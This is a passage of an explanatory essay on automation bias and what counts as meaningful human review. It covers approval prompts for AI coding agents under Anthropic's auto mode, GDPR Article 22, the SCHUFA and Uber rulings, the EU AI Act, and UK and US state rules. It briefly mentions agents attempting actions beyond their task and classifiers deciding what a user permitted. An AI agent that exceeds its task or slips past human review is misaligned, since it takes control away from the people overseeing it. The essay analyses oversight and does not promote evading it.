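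The feedback loop is a plausible risk, but they have not demonstrated it. Their argument about skills has more support, but it counts less against auto mode than it might seem, because a programmer who approves prompts without reading them gets very little practice. They also reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent's user has to authorise actions while keeping track of a plan that is still in progress.

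Mitchell and colleagues do not want people to approve everything either. Their proposals include limits within which an agent can act freely and automatic checks of anything that does not require judgement. The disagreement is over the remaining actions. When auto mode's classifier decides whether "clean up the PR" permits a force-push, it is interpreting what the user meant, which is the kind of judgement they want to keep with people. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

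Some users already divide the work this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at Gusto who checks every action by hand when the agent is working on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these satisfied customers, so their accounts show that the division is workable for some teams, but not how many errors it prevents.

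Long unattended runs make the remaining approvals harder. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, and describes an agent at the robotics company Nuro that ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. If such a run stops with a request to delete branches, the programmer who finds it in the morning has seven hours of work to catch up on before she can judge the request. A short prompt would be of little use to her, because she would need the original instruction, the list of branches and the steps that led the agent to choose them.

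## What the law counts as human review

Most laws on human review would not cover the branch deletion, because they apply to decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or medical treatment. Some of these laws require an organisation to give the reviewer the training and power to intervene, but a reviewer can have both and still rubber-stamp cases. Others require the reviewer to consider each case, which rules out approving it unread.

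### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When relying on a contract or consent, the organisation must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their views and contest the decision. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from judging human behaviour solely by automated processing.

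Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2017, a human click is not enough to take a decision outside Article 22. If it were, organisations could easily avoid the article. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), explains that the person's involvement has to be more than a token gesture. She needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and she should consider all the relevant data. A reviewer who approves without looking fails that last condition, however senior she is. The UK's ICO added in 2019 that automation bias could cause a system with human reviewers to count as solely automated.

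Article 22 applies to each decision separately, so careful review of escalated cases does not change the legal status of the cases that the filter decides alone. If recruitment software rejects 900 applicants and escalates 100, the 900 rejections are solely automated even if the recruiter reads all 100 escalated files.

### The SCHUFA judgment and the Uber drivers

In 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal.

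Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, read the judgment as covering cases where the person who makes the final decision has real power to depart from the score, so that power alone does not make a review count. But the Court did not explain how to distinguish strong reliance from agreement. A lender that examined every file and agreed with an excellent score 99% of the time would have the same statistics as one that copied the score.

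In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had failed to show that its staff played more than a symbolic role in deactivating several drivers' accounts. Uber's software had detected signs of fraud, and the company said that its staff had reviewed the evidence. A lower court had accepted this claim in 2021. The appeal court noted that Uber had not explained the staff's qualifications and that nobody had discussed the allegations with the drivers. Uber therefore lost partly for lack of evidence, which could happen to any organisation that keeps no record of what its reviewers do.

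In a separate Uber case, the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 in August 2026 for automatically deactivating drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covers incidents from 2018 to 2022, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed. It denies ever having automated permanent deactivations, according to Newsbeast's *Ολλανδία*. Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026) reports that Uber's current policies include human review. The court may therefore have to decide how much humans were involved in the permanent deactivations.

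### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit, public benefits and border control. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act defines as a possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

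These duties do not apply yet. Most would have started in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

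The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a database. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, for example by comparing a traveller with her passport photo. Two people who see the same blurred image and match score may still make the same mistake.

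Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act's division of duties does not match the causes of automation bias. Article 14 makes the provider responsible for awareness of the bias. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, staffing and the rest of the working environment. They think it plausible to read Articles 14 and 26 together, so that deployers must also address the causes they control, but Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

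They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a notification requirement and just put a warning in the manual. They reject this interpretation because the Act requires oversight to be effective. Skitka's second experiment supports their concern, because explaining the errors to participants did not reduce omission errors.

A provider might instead encourage reviewers to reject the system's advice too often. Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, so a provider trying to comply has more reason to worry about reviewers who follow the system too readily than about those who ignore good advice. Some of the resulting harm would fall on the people affected by the decisions.

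### The UK's rules since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with effect from 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The change put the regulators' test into statute but loosened the restrictions on decisions that fail it. According to Mondaq's *UK Data Protection And Privacy Reform Goes Live* (2026), organisations may now automate significant decisions if they inform people, let them make representations and challenge the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information.

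According to draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a person reviewing automated decision-making (ADM) should assess the decision before it takes effect, consider the relevant data and understand the system's logic and limitations. The reviewer also needs the discretion and authority to change the result. These requirements apply to every decision, so spot checks are not enough. The organisation should also keep a record of how a person was involved.

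The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* applies the test to recruitment. In its case study, software rates candidates red, amber or green, and the hiring manager has been trained to review every score. The manager concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as rubber-stamped and therefore solely automated. So the same manager can review some candidates meaningfully and not others. Most of the employers the ICO dealt with had thought their tools only supported human decisions.

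The guidance still appears to be a draft. The consultation closed in May 2026, but the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, lists guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The Information Commission had by then taken over the ICO's functions, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The regulator must also write a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account. The code is unlikely to take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

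### State rules in the US

California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in areas such as hiring, housing and healthcare. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Without such a person, the business must notify people, explain its use of the technology on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. The state approved the regulations in September 2025, but these duties start on 1 January 2027, according to Rijo.

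A separate California law on health insurance, Senate Bill 1120, has been in force since January 2025. It lets insurers use AI to review requests and claims, but the software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances. A doctor who signed denials in batches without opening the records, as former Cigna employees described, could not meet this requirement.

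Arizona goes further in specifying how the reviewer must reach a decision. Since July 2026, a medical director there has had to individually review each denial based on medical necessity and exercise independent medical judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Federal law governs health plans that employers fund themselves, so state insurance laws like these generally do not apply to them.

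Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are developing rules for AI in government that include human review. Spatola warns that policymakers who make review the main safeguard may confuse a human's presence with human judgement.

### A reviewer who approves 99% of cases in eight seconds each

Suppose recruitment software decides the clear applications and escalates the doubtful ones with a recommendation to reject. A trained recruiter with full authority to overrule the software spends eight seconds on each recommendation and approves 99% of them. Her training and authority satisfy part of every rule in the table. For the last row, suppose she is instead a doctor who approves denials of treatment.

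| Rule | Status in November 2026 | What the eight seconds put in doubt | If her review does not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | Whether she considered the relevant data | The rejection is unlawful unless an exception applies |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Applies from 2 December 2027 | Whether oversight is effective and she has enough support | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
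| UK GDPR, Article 22A | In force, with guidance in draft | Whether she assessed this applicant | The rejection is usually lawful, but only with safeguards |
| California privacy regulations | Duties start on 1 January 2027 | Whether she analysed the output and other information | The employer owes notice, access and, with exceptions, an opt-out |
| California Senate Bill 1120 | In force | Whether she considered the patient's history and circumstances | The insurer has broken the law |

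On a narrow reading, the reviewer would probably meet the AI Act's duties, because the Act requires her to be able to intervene but does not expressly require her to examine each case. She would probably fail the other tests unless the files were very short. Laux and Ruschemeier likewise conclude that a decision can comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still be solely automated under the GDPR.

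None of these rules sets a minimum time or a maximum approval rate. At 240 words a minute, the recruiter could read about 32 words in eight seconds, which is enough to confirm that an applicant lacks a required licence but not to weigh up a CV. A quick decision can still be a real one. In Yan's study, the people who saw every action took about as long and refused most of the actions that went beyond the task. But Yan's prompts were short, and the recruiter's cases are supposed to be the doubtful ones. She also spends the same time on every file, which is suspicious because some must be harder than others.

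The 99% is weaker evidence, because its meaning depends on how many of the recommendations are wrong.

Except for the AI Act, these rules depend mainly on whether the reviewer examined the case, and much less on whether she was right. A regulator would therefore need to know what the screen showed her, whether she opened the CV, and how long experienced colleagues spend on the same files. It should also ask about her daily quota and what happened to her when she overruled the software.

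Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts in psychology could examine the time stamps of decisions for signs of inattention. They think a single decision will rarely prove automation bias, and that re-enacting the review as an experiment would usually cost too much. But the logs may not contain enough detail. The AI Act will require deployers to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, but it specifies that the logs must identify the people who verified a result only for remote biometric identification. Under the GDPR, the employer must be able to show that it complied, so missing records should count against it.

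A second review of her decisions would show whether errors got through. Suppose she decided 1,000 cases and overruled the software in ten, and independent recruiters then found 20 plainly wrong decisions in a random sample of 200 of her approvals. That implies about 99 wrong approvals among all 990. Even if she was right all ten times she overruled the software, she caught only 10 of 109 bad recommendations, or 9%. Together with logs showing that she never opened the CVs, this would be strong evidence of rubber-stamping. If the 20 were ambiguous cases on which the recruiters themselves disagreed, the regulator could learn little about her from the sample.

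### Whether to keep the mandates

Green argues that oversight rules can do harm even when organisations follow them. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. Such policies can legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say. The agency may never have to show that the algorithm is accurate, fair or suitable for the task.

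Article 22 adds to this problem because its restriction on automated decisions no longer applies once a person's review counts. Organisations therefore have a reason to find the cheapest reviewer who will meet the requirement. The AI Act has a similar weakness. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that it exempts some systems from the high-risk rules because they are not meant to replace or influence a human assessment without proper review. Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify, and the exemption takes no account of how automation bias might affect that review.

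But some reviewers do correct the software, as the call workers in Allegheny County did, and abolishing mandates for human review could remove those reviewers too. Mandates also give people a requirement they can enforce. The Uber drivers won in Amsterdam because the law required more than a symbolic review. Without that requirement, they would have had to show that the fraud findings were wrong, using information that Uber held.

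Green proposes keeping human oversight where an agency can show beforehand that it works. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the AI Act to refer to current research on automation bias, perhaps with a checklist of causes and remedies. They think testing each oversight scheme for the bias could be a "gold standard", but expect little support for requiring such tests because of the cost. The cost would be easiest to justify where a wrong approval does serious harm and a company uses the same scheme for thousands of decisions.

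UK employers can instead acknowledge that the software makes the decision and apply the safeguards. This avoids the false reassurance that Green criticises, but a person then looks at a rejection only if the applicant asks. Many applicants won't ask, just as Cigna expected few patients to appeal.
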